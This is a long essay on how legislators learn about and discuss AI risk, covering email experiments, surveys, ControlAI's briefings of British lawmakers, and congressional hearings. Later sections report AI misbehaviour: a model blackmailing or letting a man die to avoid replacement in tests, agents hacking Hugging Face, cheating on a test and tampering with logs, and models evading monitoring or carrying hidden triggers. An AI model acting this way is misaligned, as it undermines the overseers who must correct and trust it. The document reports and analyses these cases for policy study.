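Some emails told a story, and others gave expert information with a fact sheet. Each kind focused either on the economy and competition between countries or on social and ethical effects. One story described the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Another described Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. A control group received only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar. The researchers recorded who clicked on a story or fact sheet and who signed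 up for or attended the webinar.

Legislators who received a story were 30 percent more engaged than the control group. Stories did about as well as expert information, which surprised the researchers because people who work on AI policy put so much weight on technical expertise. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about the economy among legislators of both parties.

Schiff and Schiff assigned the stories at random, so a prior interest in AI cannot explain the difference. The experiment therefore shows that an account of AI written for non-specialists can make legislators more likely to click on a link. A click shows curiosity rather than a change of opinion, although Schiff and Schiff call the stories persuasive, and in many offices an aide may have done the clicking. The control group also had less to click on, which may account for part of the gap. The 30 percent difference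 is relative, so if 10 in every 100 control offices had responded, 13 in every 100 offices that received a story would have done so.

The story about Williams's arrest was about institutional harm, and the story about China was about a rival state. Neither was about loss of control, so the experiment can't show whether legislators would have ignored a story about an AI system that resisted being switched off. It does suggest that in 2021 they were open to more than one way of seeing AI.

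Legislators were more likely to respond if their state had not yet passed a law on AI. This resembles McCombs's finding that voters who feel unsure about a topic follow the media's priorities most closely. But response rates were also much higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, so the offices that most needed information often had the least staff and time to take it in.

### Who leads whom on Twitter

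Researchers cannot experimentally vary national discussion of AI, so they have to use timing to study whether Congress follows it. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public tweets tagged #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keywords to identify three frames: innovation, ethics, and competition with other countries, chiefly China. A tweet or article could contain more than one frame.

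At the start of 2017, almost none of Congress's tweets about AI used the ethics frame. By the end of 2019, about half did, a larger share than used the innovation frame. Members of Congress were therefore talking about the ethics of AI three years before ChatGPT. But only 413 congressional tweets used the ethics frame in the whole period, and fewer than half of the 612 members who tweeted at all ever mentioned AI.

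Schiff first tested whether one group's output rose in the same weeks as another's. The table shows how much the second group's weekly output changed when the first group's rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies from week to week. P-values are in brackets.

| Possible influence | All AI messages | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public on Congress | +22.4% (0.003) | +20.2% (0.015) | +13.1% (0.149) | +3.7% (0.733) |
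| *New York Times* on Congress | +13.1% (0.024) | +18.0% (0.012) | +13.6% (0.079) | +3.7% (0.736) |
| Congress on public | +2.4% (0.002) | +1.7% (0.042) | +2.8% (0.161) | +1.4% (0.694) |
| Congress on *New York Times* | +8.5% (0.010) | +9.0% (0.003) | +6.1% (0.119) | +1.2% (0.740) |

Members of Congress tweeted noticeably more about AI in weeks when the public did, but when Congress's tweets about AI surged, the public's hardly changed. Congress and the newspaper seem to have influenced each other.

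A comparison within a single week can't show who spoke first, so Schiff also used vector autoregression (VAR), a method that predicts the present from the past. In simplified form, the equation for Congress is:

C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + p₁P(t−1) + p₂P(t−2) + n₁N(t−1) + n₂N(t−2) + error

C, P and N are the numbers of AI messages from Congress, the public and the newspaper. This week is t, last week is t−1, and the week before is t−2. The C terms on the right account for Congress's own earlier messages, since one busy week often follows another. If the public's earlier tweets still improve the forecast with those terms included, p₁ and p₂ together have an effect, and the public "leads" Congress. The public and the newspaper have similar equations, and the model estimates all three together, so it can detect influence in either direction.

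In this model the public led Congress, but not the reverse. The public's tweets accounted for about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI. The newspaper's effect on Congress was smaller and may have been zero. When Schiff ran the model separately for each frame, the public led Congress on innovation, but he did not detect an effect for ethics or competition.

VAR can show that one group regularly moves before another and that its movements help predict the other's, but not that the first group causes the second to act. If a company releases a striking new product, enthusiasts might tweet about it the same day and congressional staff the following week. The model would then show the public leading Congress, even if nobody in Congress had read the enthusiasts' tweets. Schiff warns against a causal reading for this kind of reason, although he doubts that many outside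 events reach Congress except through the media and the public. The model also covers only the previous two weeks, so if a senator read a book over the summer and used it in a bill a year later, the model would not detect the book's influence.

Schiff did not detect an influence of press coverage of AI ethics on Congress, but this does not show that there was none. In the same-week comparison, the newspaper's estimated effect on Congress was as large for ethics as for AI in general, at 13 to 14 percent, but it was less certain, probably because Congress sent so few tweets about ethics. His sample of the public is also unusual, since few people label their tweets #AI. He notes that politically relevant Twitter users tend to be younger, better educated and more often male than the population.

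None of the three frames is specifically about loss of control. Schiff writes that an "AI safety" frame, which combines parts of the ethics frame with existential risk, gained ground in the 2020s, after his data end. The idea was already available to American officials in 2017, when a Department of Homeland Security analysis that he cites included "Threat to Humanity" as one of its seven frames.

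### Politicians on Sweden's opinion pages

Swedish opinion pieces show some of what politicians chose to say about AI in the press before and after ChatGPT. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces published between 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI. They found 318 and judged 74 to be really about AI.

Three academics divided these pieces among themselves and recorded whether each one's main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Short-term risks were concrete and current, such as police use of facial recognition that makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups. Long-term risks were hypothetical or threatened humanity's existence, so this category includes other risks besides loss of control.

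Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 pieces and academics wrote 31. None of the politicians' pieces was about long-term risk, three were about short-term risk, and most raised no risk. The published breakdown accounts for only 12 of the 14. Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of those eight. None of the computer scientists wrote about long-term risk. The number of articles rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, and those on short-term risk increased most.

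These results only partly support the idea that politicians have adopted a picture of AI risk as people and institutions behaving badly with AI. The Swedish politicians left out loss of control, but they also mostly left out misuse and institutional harm. A politician who relied on the opinion pages would have found computer scientists writing about bias and unreliability, and very few people writing about extinction.

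Fourteen articles are little evidence about a country's politicians. An opinion piece shows what its author wanted to publish and an editor accepted, and a member of parliament who is privately worried about superintelligence may prefer to write about jobs. Bruinsma and colleagues did not study parliamentary debates or compare their timing with the newspapers' coverage, so they cannot show whether the press influenced parliament. They point out that the important decisions on AI regulation were being made at European Union level, which gave Swedish politicians less reason to write about the subject.

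### A survey that 2 percent answered

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), asked American state legislators what they thought of AI. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent.

When asked to choose between two views, 73 percent of respondents, including 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans, said that AI's social and ethical risks are "a major concern" and that people who innovate need to take them more seriously. The other option was that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and any such risks will not be too hard to address. Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, and 96 percent said AI should be carefully managed.

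The parties disagreed more about particular uses. The table shows the share of each party that thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Personalised recommendations, such as on social media | 53% | 48% |
| Policing | 51% | 18% |
| Automating jobs | 30% | 18% |
| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

The low response rate is a serious weakness because legislators who answer questions about AI probably care about it more than the 98 percent who didn't respond. The survey was also a follow-up to the email experiment, so some respondents may have recently read about Williams's arrest or the race with China. Staff members could answer for their legislator. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but only 54 percent of all state legislators. The sample included only about 43 Democrats, so the six-point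 gap between the parties on ethics could easily be due to chance.

The questionnaire didn't mention loss of control, alignment or extinction, so even a perfect sample could not have shown what legislators thought about them. The closest it came was to state that AI weapons "could be dangerous or lead to a reckless arms race" and that self-driving cars might malfunction or be hacked. A legislator worried about superintelligence would have had to choose the same answer as one worried about biased hiring software. The 73 percent figure is therefore evidence of concern about AI, but little evidence of which framing of the risk respondents had in mind.

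The survey also asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. On ethical and social questions, both parties put academics and think tanks second on average. The media was one of the seven groups, but Jacobson and colleagues do not report its rank. It would have been useful to know, although politicians influenced by the news may not realize it or want to admit it.

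### How a bill can change its problem

Jacobson and colleagues also studied four state laws on AI from 2019 to 2022, using records of hearings, debates and votes. These cases are better evidence of how legislators behave than the survey is, and they show that a bill's wording does not always reflect what its sponsor thinks.

In 2019 Idaho became the first state to regulate AI in pretrial risk assessment, which estimates whether a defendant can safely go home before trial. The bill's Republican sponsor, Chaney, and his supporters first argued that such software could let racial bias into the courts. The draft bill required proof that the software was free of bias. One opponent, a legislator, denied that such bias existed. Another, who represented the state's defence lawyers, called it "a theoretical potential problem" and said that the unfairness of the existing bail system was real.

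The supporters then changed their argument. Chaney said that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor and that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The amended bill, which passed unanimously, dropped the requirement on bias and made the documents behind the software public, with no exception for trade secrets.

The head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade association of bail insurers, was a leading supporter of the bill and had a central part in drafting it. Risk assessment threatens the insurers' business, because defendants who go home without bail don't need bail insurance. Some of Idaho's legislators had probably absorbed the critics' worries about opaque algorithms, but an industry that wanted to protect its income had supplied part of the argument. The final law alone therefore doesn't show how widely legislators shared those worries.

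Chaney may have had the film *Minority Report* in mind in his speech, though the quoted passage does not name it. After warning that people were becoming desensitised to technology, he asked what things would be like in 2054, the year in which the film is set. In the film, police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. If he was thinking of it, it gave him an example of institutional harm, in which a state relies too much on prediction.

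In Illinois and Colorado, the problem a bill addressed affected how legislators voted. In 2019 both parties in Illinois supported a law that made employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on racial discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill that restricted facial recognition in schools and law enforcement won some Republican support. Racial bias was only one of the problems discussed, and all six academics who testified or submitted evidence supported the bill.

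Because AI touches so many subjects, a bill's supporters can attach it to the policy area where it will meet the least resistance, such as education or consumer protection. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". A sponsor worried about discrimination may therefore introduce a bill about transparency, and one worried about loss of control might write a bill about cybersecurity because colleagues are more likely to vote for it.

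The study covers only a few bills, all of which became law before ChatGPT was released. Supporters of bills that failed might have used other arguments. The study also does not trace where the laws' sponsors got their ideas, so it cannot show whether a book or news story prompted any of the laws.

### Briefings for British lawmakers

The studies so far do not establish what legislators know about loss of control. ControlAI is a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Since 2024, its staff have explained the risk to British lawmakers in private meetings and then asked them to publicly support a statement on it.

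*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings held between late 2024 and May 2025. Slightly more than a third of the lawmakers sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly because they sometimes used a chatbot for tasks such as drafting a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes."

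She attributes this mainly to a lack of time. A member of the Commons usually has three to five staff, many of whom deal with constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have no staff. Many members welcomed the chance to ask questions they thought might be silly.

The lawmakers' objections were mostly about people and institutions. Some suspected that technology executives exaggerated the danger to attract investment. One was confident that a company's board would stop it from building an unacceptably dangerous system, saying, "That is what boards are for!" Others were fatalistic and asked how governments could manage something so powerful when they had not even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. García Martínez also encountered the belief that an AI system must be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. People who believe this have heard of machines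 that turn on their makers, but not the technical explanation of how this could happen without the system being conscious or evil.

García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 126 to lawmakers and 14 to staff alone. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she reports that lawmakers were "very surprised" to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist being shut down. She saw no large differences between parties. A background in computer science, an interest in problems such as climate change, or a child who worked in technology affected how a meeting went more than party did.

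#### What the signatures mean

About a third of the lawmakers in the first report supported ControlAI's statement. By February 2026 more than 100 lawmakers had, although staffers and members of parliament had warned at the start that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

García Martínez treats a signature as a sign that a lawmaker understands the problem, but a lawmaker could agree with the statement without that understanding. Its first sentence says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company leaders have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. The signatories then praise specialised AI, say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. The statement does not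 mention alignment or loss of control, or explain why superintelligence would be dangerous. A lawmaker who expected a hostile country to use superintelligence as a weapon could honestly sign it.

Later signatures are weaker evidence of understanding than the first ones. García Martínez says support grew faster once 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, because those signatories introduced colleagues to the campaign and members found it easier to join people they trusted. This is normal for a political campaign, but some lawmakers may therefore have relied more on a colleague's judgement than on an argument about AI.

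On the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others in Britain. They counted 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, including 93 who sat at Westminster, and found that about 48.5 percent of the lawmakers who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. They concluded that ControlAI, with about three staff working on British lawmakers, recruited supporters as fast as almost any campaign in the comparison, and on a much less familiar issue.

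This assessment comes from outside ControlAI but is not independent. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and whose founders include ControlAI staff. They disclose these ties and say that ControlAI commented on their draft. They recommend giving ControlAI more money.

Their comparison also depends on what they count. They measure from December 2024 and arrive at 16 months, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, which would make it about 20. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on European Union membership, signed up 87 members of the Commons in about a year. ControlAI signed up roughly half as many there, since its Westminster supporters were split almost evenly between the two houses. But the referendum already had wide public support and a friendly press. The figures show that ControlAI is good at collecting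 signatures, but the comparison does not measure what the signatories understood.

#### Newspaper cuttings in the meeting room

The briefings are also one way news coverage reaches lawmakers. García Martínez usually brought recent articles to meetings, partly to show that the public cared about the subject. More often than not, the lawmaker asked to keep them. Her examples include an article in *The Times* about a version of ChatGPT that tried to avoid being shut down, a *Newsweek* opinion piece about a race to human extinction, and two pieces about misuse, one on biological weapons and one on cyberattacks.

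Counts of news coverage don't show which articles advocates and companies give to lawmakers. Existential risk appeared in about 7 percent of the articles on AI harms in Allaham and colleagues' worldwide study, but a lawmaker who met ControlAI might leave with several articles on the subject. Companies can likewise hand out articles about productivity. A busy politician's reading about AI may depend more on who supplies the articles than on what newspapers print.

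Briefings also make it harder to trace a politician's ideas to a book. García Martínez recommends the line that AI is "grown, not built", which she takes from *The Compendium*, a 2024 publication by Connor Leahy and others. Yudkowsky and Soares use almost the same phrase, "grown, not crafted", in their book, which came out a year later. A member of parliament who used the phrase in a debate might have got it from the bestseller, from ControlAI or from a colleague.

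### What lawmakers knew about alignment

None of these studies asked legislators what "alignment" meant or why an AI system might resist correction. The best evidence of what they already knew is the surprise García Martínez describes. If lawmakers assumed that engineers must have programmed any deception, they were thinking of AI as ordinary software and would naturally have looked for someone to blame.

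García Martínez quotes similar reports from Washington by an American advocate who writes as Mass_Driver. In February 2025, the advocate met a member of the House of Representatives who did not know that people cannot simply read a large language model's workings. Two months later, the director of another member's district office asked for material to help explain what a data centre was.

These anecdotes come from campaigners, who have a reason to remember the lawmakers who knew little, because such cases support their call for more briefings. García Martínez and Mass_Driver both use their stories to argue that advocacy needs more resources. The lawmakers they met were also not a random sample. Those who accepted a meeting may have been unusually curious about AI, or may have felt they knew less than their colleagues.

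In a speech to the Munich Security Conference in early 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's secretary of state for science and technology, distinguished the misuse of AI from loss of control. He said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people who misuse them, and that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. Officials may have drafted the speech, so it is better evidence of the government's position than of Kyle's own knowledge. He credited the idea to the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, not to a book or the news.

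If the campaigners' accounts are roughly right, many legislators had not got a settled picture of AI risk from popular books, the media or anywhere else. They reasoned from their experience of using a chatbot, their distrust of technology companies or their trust in boards of directors. That would explain why they left out loss of control, even if the media had not taught them to see AI risk as misuse.

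ControlAI could test this at little cost because it already contacts far more lawmakers than it can meet at once. It could choose at random whom to brief first. Before the first meetings, an independent researcher could ask all of these lawmakers to explain in their own words how AI might cause a catastrophe, and then ask again a few months later. The first answers would show what lawmakers had picked up without a briefing, and the later ones would show whether those who had met ControlAI could explain the problem any better than those still waiting.

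## How hearings talk about alignment and control

The surveys and experiments on legislators did not cover loss of control. Transcripts of congressional hearings fill part of that gap, because they record what members say about the subject and what they ask after a witness explains it. Members of Congress have talked about machines escaping human control since at least 2023, sometimes before any witness mentioned it, but their next questions were usually about companies, elections or China.

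### Six hearings on the oversight of AI

In 2023 and 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings called "Oversight of AI". Three were about how to regulate AI, and the others covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all 15 hours of testimony to find out which beliefs about AI the industry put forward and senators accepted.

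Leach identifies three dominant ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies must build it so that American values and markets prevail over China's. Neither misuse nor loss of control is among them.

Leach argues that senators repeated the industry's promises and dropped the caveats. In her best example, Sam Altman said at the first hearing that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help with climate change and cancer, but added that its current systems could not. At the second hearing, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

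Some of Leach's other examples don't show ideas passing from the industry to senators. She quotes William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker, who used the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. She also quotes two company witnesses, Dally and Rijul Gupta, on rivalry between countries, but Senator Chris Coons had contrasted Chinese and American values at the first hearing, before either of them testified.

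The study also cannot show how often anyone mentioned loss of control. Leach grouped passages of one to six lines into themes and wrote memos only about which shared understandings of AI came up. She did not sort passages by type of harm. She gives no counts and mentions no second coder, so "dominant" is her own judgement. She took a critical standpoint from the start, setting out to examine the industry's influence, and she agrees with Emily Bender that AI models copy and do not learn.

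Her witness totals are inconsistent too. She writes that 21 people testified, and her appendix lists 21, but elsewhere she says industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants". The appendix lists eight people only as tech industry. Five more either combined industry work with another role or had left the industry. Her claim that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the industry depends on counting those five.

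Leach's choice of quotations also matters. As evidence of the shared belief in benefits, she cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's estimate that AI as capable as people would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Right after giving that estimate, Russell told senators that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had warned in 1951 that people should expect such machines to take control.

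### Two meanings of "control" in July 2023

Russell was speaking at the second hearing, on July 25, 2023. The other witnesses were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

Blumenthal brought up loss of control before any of the witnesses had spoken. He said people were gripped by "the science fiction image of an intelligence device out of control", and that the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced such fears. He wanted the government to pay for research on countermeasures, for instance against an AI system that was "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off".

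That phrase suggests that someone would have to program the system to resist. García Martínez later found the same assumption among British lawmakers, who were surprised to learn that no engineer does this. Blumenthal did concede that a disaster might come from mistakes rather than malice.

Russell said he had spent most of the past decade on the problem of control, or how to keep power "forever over entities more powerful than ourselves". As in *Human Compatible*, he traced the problem to badly specified objectives, and gave the example of social media algorithms that manipulate users to get clicks. He said large language models were worse in one respect, because nobody knows what their objectives are. They learn to imitate people, he said, and probably pick up human goals in the process. The rules he proposed included a kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied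 itself, three years before the House bill of that name.

Bengio listed the loss of control of superhuman AI among future risks. He distinguished malicious people who use AI to do harm from AI systems that develop harmful strategies unintentionally. Amodei, who heads a company founded to make AI safe, named autonomous models as a possible long-term threat to humanity, but he spent most of his opening statement on misuse because he thought it was both severe and close. He expected that within two or three years AI might be able to supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon. Senators could have come away from his testimony worried about terrorists.

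In the first round of questions, no senator asked about machines escaping control. Blumenthal asked about threats to the 2024 election. Amy Klobuchar asked about fake political videos and about scammers who clone a granddaughter's voice to steal her grandmother's money. Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and about musicians whose work AI could imitate. These questions count against Leach's claim that talk of benefits pushes aside harms such as scams against older Americans.

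Josh Hawley, then the subcommittee's senior Republican, began with "who controls this technology currently". He meant Google, which reportedly owned at least 10 percent of Anthropic. In his opening statement he had described the "true nightmare" as a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. "Control" is as ambiguous as "alignment", since Hawley was asking which people were in charge of the machines while Russell was asking how people could stay in charge of them.

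In the second round, Blumenthal returned to the subject and described an AI system that could decide "on its own" to create a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply. He asked whether countermeasures were possible and whether a new agency should develop them. Amodei said that officials first needed ways to measure the risk, because any regulation would otherwise be a rubber stamp. Bengio calculated that good regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely, but could not rule one out. Russell suggested computers that would run only programs they could prove safe. He also wanted regulators to be able to recall a system that broke the rules until its developer could show that it would never do so again. This would give companies a strong reason to understand how their systems worked.

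This was a serious discussion of the technical problem, and a senator had asked for it. But Hawley spoke next and asked about Taiwanese chips, then about Kenyan workers who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT for between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. His source was a *Wall Street Journal* article, which he entered into the record. This is unusually clear evidence that a news story prompted a senator's question, and the story was about institutional harm.

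Leach quotes Blumenthal's prediction that a pause in AI development would not happen, and concludes that Blumenthal would not consider slowing the technology or limiting its makers. Yet at the same hearing Blumenthal proposed licences for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, independent testing and a regulator with real power to enforce its rules. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *partial transcript of recent senate hearing discussing ai x* gives a very different impression, describing a surprising amount of discussion of existential risk. The post collects quotations on that subject, while Leach was collecting signs of industry influence, and the long hearing contained plenty of both.

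### A House hearing about China

Loss of control came up at a June 2025 hearing on another subject, held by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). The chairman, John Moolenaar, opened with chip smuggling, propaganda and a "new Cold War".

A member was again the first to mention loss of control. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, had already shown a therapy chatbot that approved of a teenager getting rid of his parents, and a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. He then played a clip that he said came from *The Matrix* and showed people fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He described the army as a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human abilities and can act without people. Within a few sentences, he moved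 from AI that nobody controls to AI controlled by China, saying that China was trying to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". It is unclear whether "which" referred to China or the AGI.

Two witnesses separated these dangers more carefully. Mark Beall, of the AI Policy Network, said that the United States was in two races, one with China for economic and military advantage and one towards superintelligence. He called the second "humanity against time" because people might lose control of the result. He asked Congress for a classified programme to test whether people could lose control of AI systems or use them as weapons. But he sometimes mixed the two dangers, as when he warned of superintelligence "in the wrong hands".

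Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people could misuse AI and that AI systems could also do things their creators did not intend. He illustrated the second risk with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Anthropic gave the model emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced. Clark said that models from every major developer behaved similarly in tests, but that nobody had yet seen such behaviour in real use.

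Of the fourteen members who asked questions, four asked about AI systems acting against people's wishes. Krishnamoorthi asked Clark to confirm that, in another Anthropic experiment, an AI system had let a man die to avoid being replaced. Clark confirmed it and stressed that the conditions were extreme.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about the blackmail in Clark's newsletter and was disturbed by the idea that his computer could turn on him and use his banking data. Clark told him not to worry, because American companies did and published this research, and said the severe risks could come from Chinese models. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said developers could plant a hidden trigger and that checking one model for it would take a team about a month, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

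Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her question came close to what worries technical researchers, because the danger she described did not depend on who had built the system or why. She had spent most of her five minutes on budget cuts and infrastructure, so the witnesses had to answer in writing.

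Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, gave the best explanation of any member. He said programmers once wrote each rule that software followed, but an AI system effectively writes its own. He added that AI would soon be able to do its own research in ways people sometimes could not control. He asked how the United States could make use of this and stop China from doing the same. Clark replied that nobody would want a successor designed by a system that occasionally tries blackmail. Beall said AI systems are not really built but "grown", and he drew the red line at systems that can build their own successors.

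Moran co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act a year after this exchange. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which uses the phrase "grown, not crafted," had not yet reached the bestseller lists, so it is an unlikely source for what he said. He told the committee that he was learning how AI worked but didn't say from whom. Krishnamoorthi and Dunn both relied on Anthropic's experiments, and Krishnamoorthi had met Clark before the hearing, so at least some members were learning about loss of control directly from a company that builds the systems.

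The other ten members asked about chips, data centres, energy, jobs, deepfakes and state laws. One of them, Ritchie Torres, called for a programme with the urgency of the Manhattan Project to win the race to superintelligence, and did not mention that the winner might lose control of it. Another, Dusty Johnson, said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues, then asked whether it mattered that data centres were abroad. The fear was real, but members could fall back on familiar questions about rivalry with China.

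### Spring 2026: less hype and "our own destruction"

On March 3, 2026, a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". According to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026), the witnesses came from a medical AI company, a robot maker, Siemens and the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

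"Safety" in that title meant something AI would provide, and had little to do with keeping AI under control. Demetri Giannikopoulos of Rad AI cited an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 800,000 Americans a year, and said AI tools were already catching dangerous conditions. In the remarks Legis1 quotes from the hearing, the risks from AI that speakers raised concerned China. Damion Shelton, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, warned that Chinese humanoid robots had security flaws and sent data to remote servers. Ted Budd, the chairman, said China was well placed to spread AI quickly, and asked all four witnesses whether better access to government data would help them.

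Nobody raises loss of control in that account. A short summary may have missed a passing remark, but a long discussion was unlikely with these witnesses. The word "hype" suggests that the organisers had heard the warnings about AI and thought them exaggerated. If so, they had not simply learned about AI from sources that left out loss of control.

On April 16, members of a House Oversight subcommittee met executives and academics for an informal roundtable. The news article *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a conversation that moved between all three framings. James Walkinshaw worried that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons asked whether it should be illegal for AI to put a real person's likeness into pornography. Yassamin Ansari objected to AI's energy use and its use in the war with Iran.

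John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might prevent American forces from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral. This looks like loss of control, since a machine would be overruling its users, but it could happen even if the system followed its developer's rules exactly. Whether such a system is aligned in the technical sense depends on whose intentions count, the developer's or the commander's. McGuire had raised a difficult problem in alignment research, though the article does not record any discussion of it.

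A member, Eli Crane of Arizona, raised the largest danger when he asked whether anyone on the panel believed that, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research because people needed to know much more about how the models worked. The article reports no follow-up from Crane. Crane did not say in his question how the destruction would come about, so he may have been thinking of war or misuse as much as of a disobedient machine.

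### Rogue agents and who pays

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which gave senators a real incident to discuss. On September 30 a Senate subcommittee, with Hawley now as chair, held a hearing listed in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) as "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The title put loss of control on the agenda, although "attacks" also covers criminals who use AI.

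Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, said in his written statement that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He also described the incident, and *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports his figures. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking skills. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. They had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

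Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, explained why he expected worse. His spoken statement (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*) begins with the companies' plan to have AI systems take over AI research. He gave this about a 50 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028. He said people would then be like the board of directors of a company made up entirely of AI systems, and would depend on those systems to tell them what was going on.

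Kokotajlo gave three reasons why it would become harder to notice that a system had the wrong goals. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test will soon be almost no guide to behaviour elsewhere. The written reasoning that researchers read to follow a model's thinking is becoming less useful. And models are becoming so good at hacking that they might destroy the evidence of their own misbehaviour. The agents in the July incident had apparently received some training meant to align them and scored reasonably well on tests of alignment. Kokotajlo compared such fixes to duct tape that will fall off later. He asked for much more openness from AI companies, and for a cut in the share of their computing power that goes into AI research, from about half to perhaps 10 percent.

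Few of the senators' reported questions took up this argument. Hawley focused on who should pay for the damage AI agents cause. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), and he held that the makers of a recklessly designed product should be liable. Rick Scott spoke about the Chinese Communist Party, and Ashley Moody about fraud and harm to children. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, doubted that voluntary promises from companies would be enough. Blumenthal urged support for a Hawley bill that would have the government test advanced AI for loss of control and other dangers.

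Senators argued about China when they discussed the prospect of AI systems building their successors. Gary Peters said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because the United States might fall behind if it slowed down. Joni Ernst said China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy.

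Gallego also asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could not clearly interpret. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing group Apollo Research, answered, "Minus 12 months." He said researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English and had no reliable way to monitor such a system. They could train other models to translate, but he called that "a very brittle solution".

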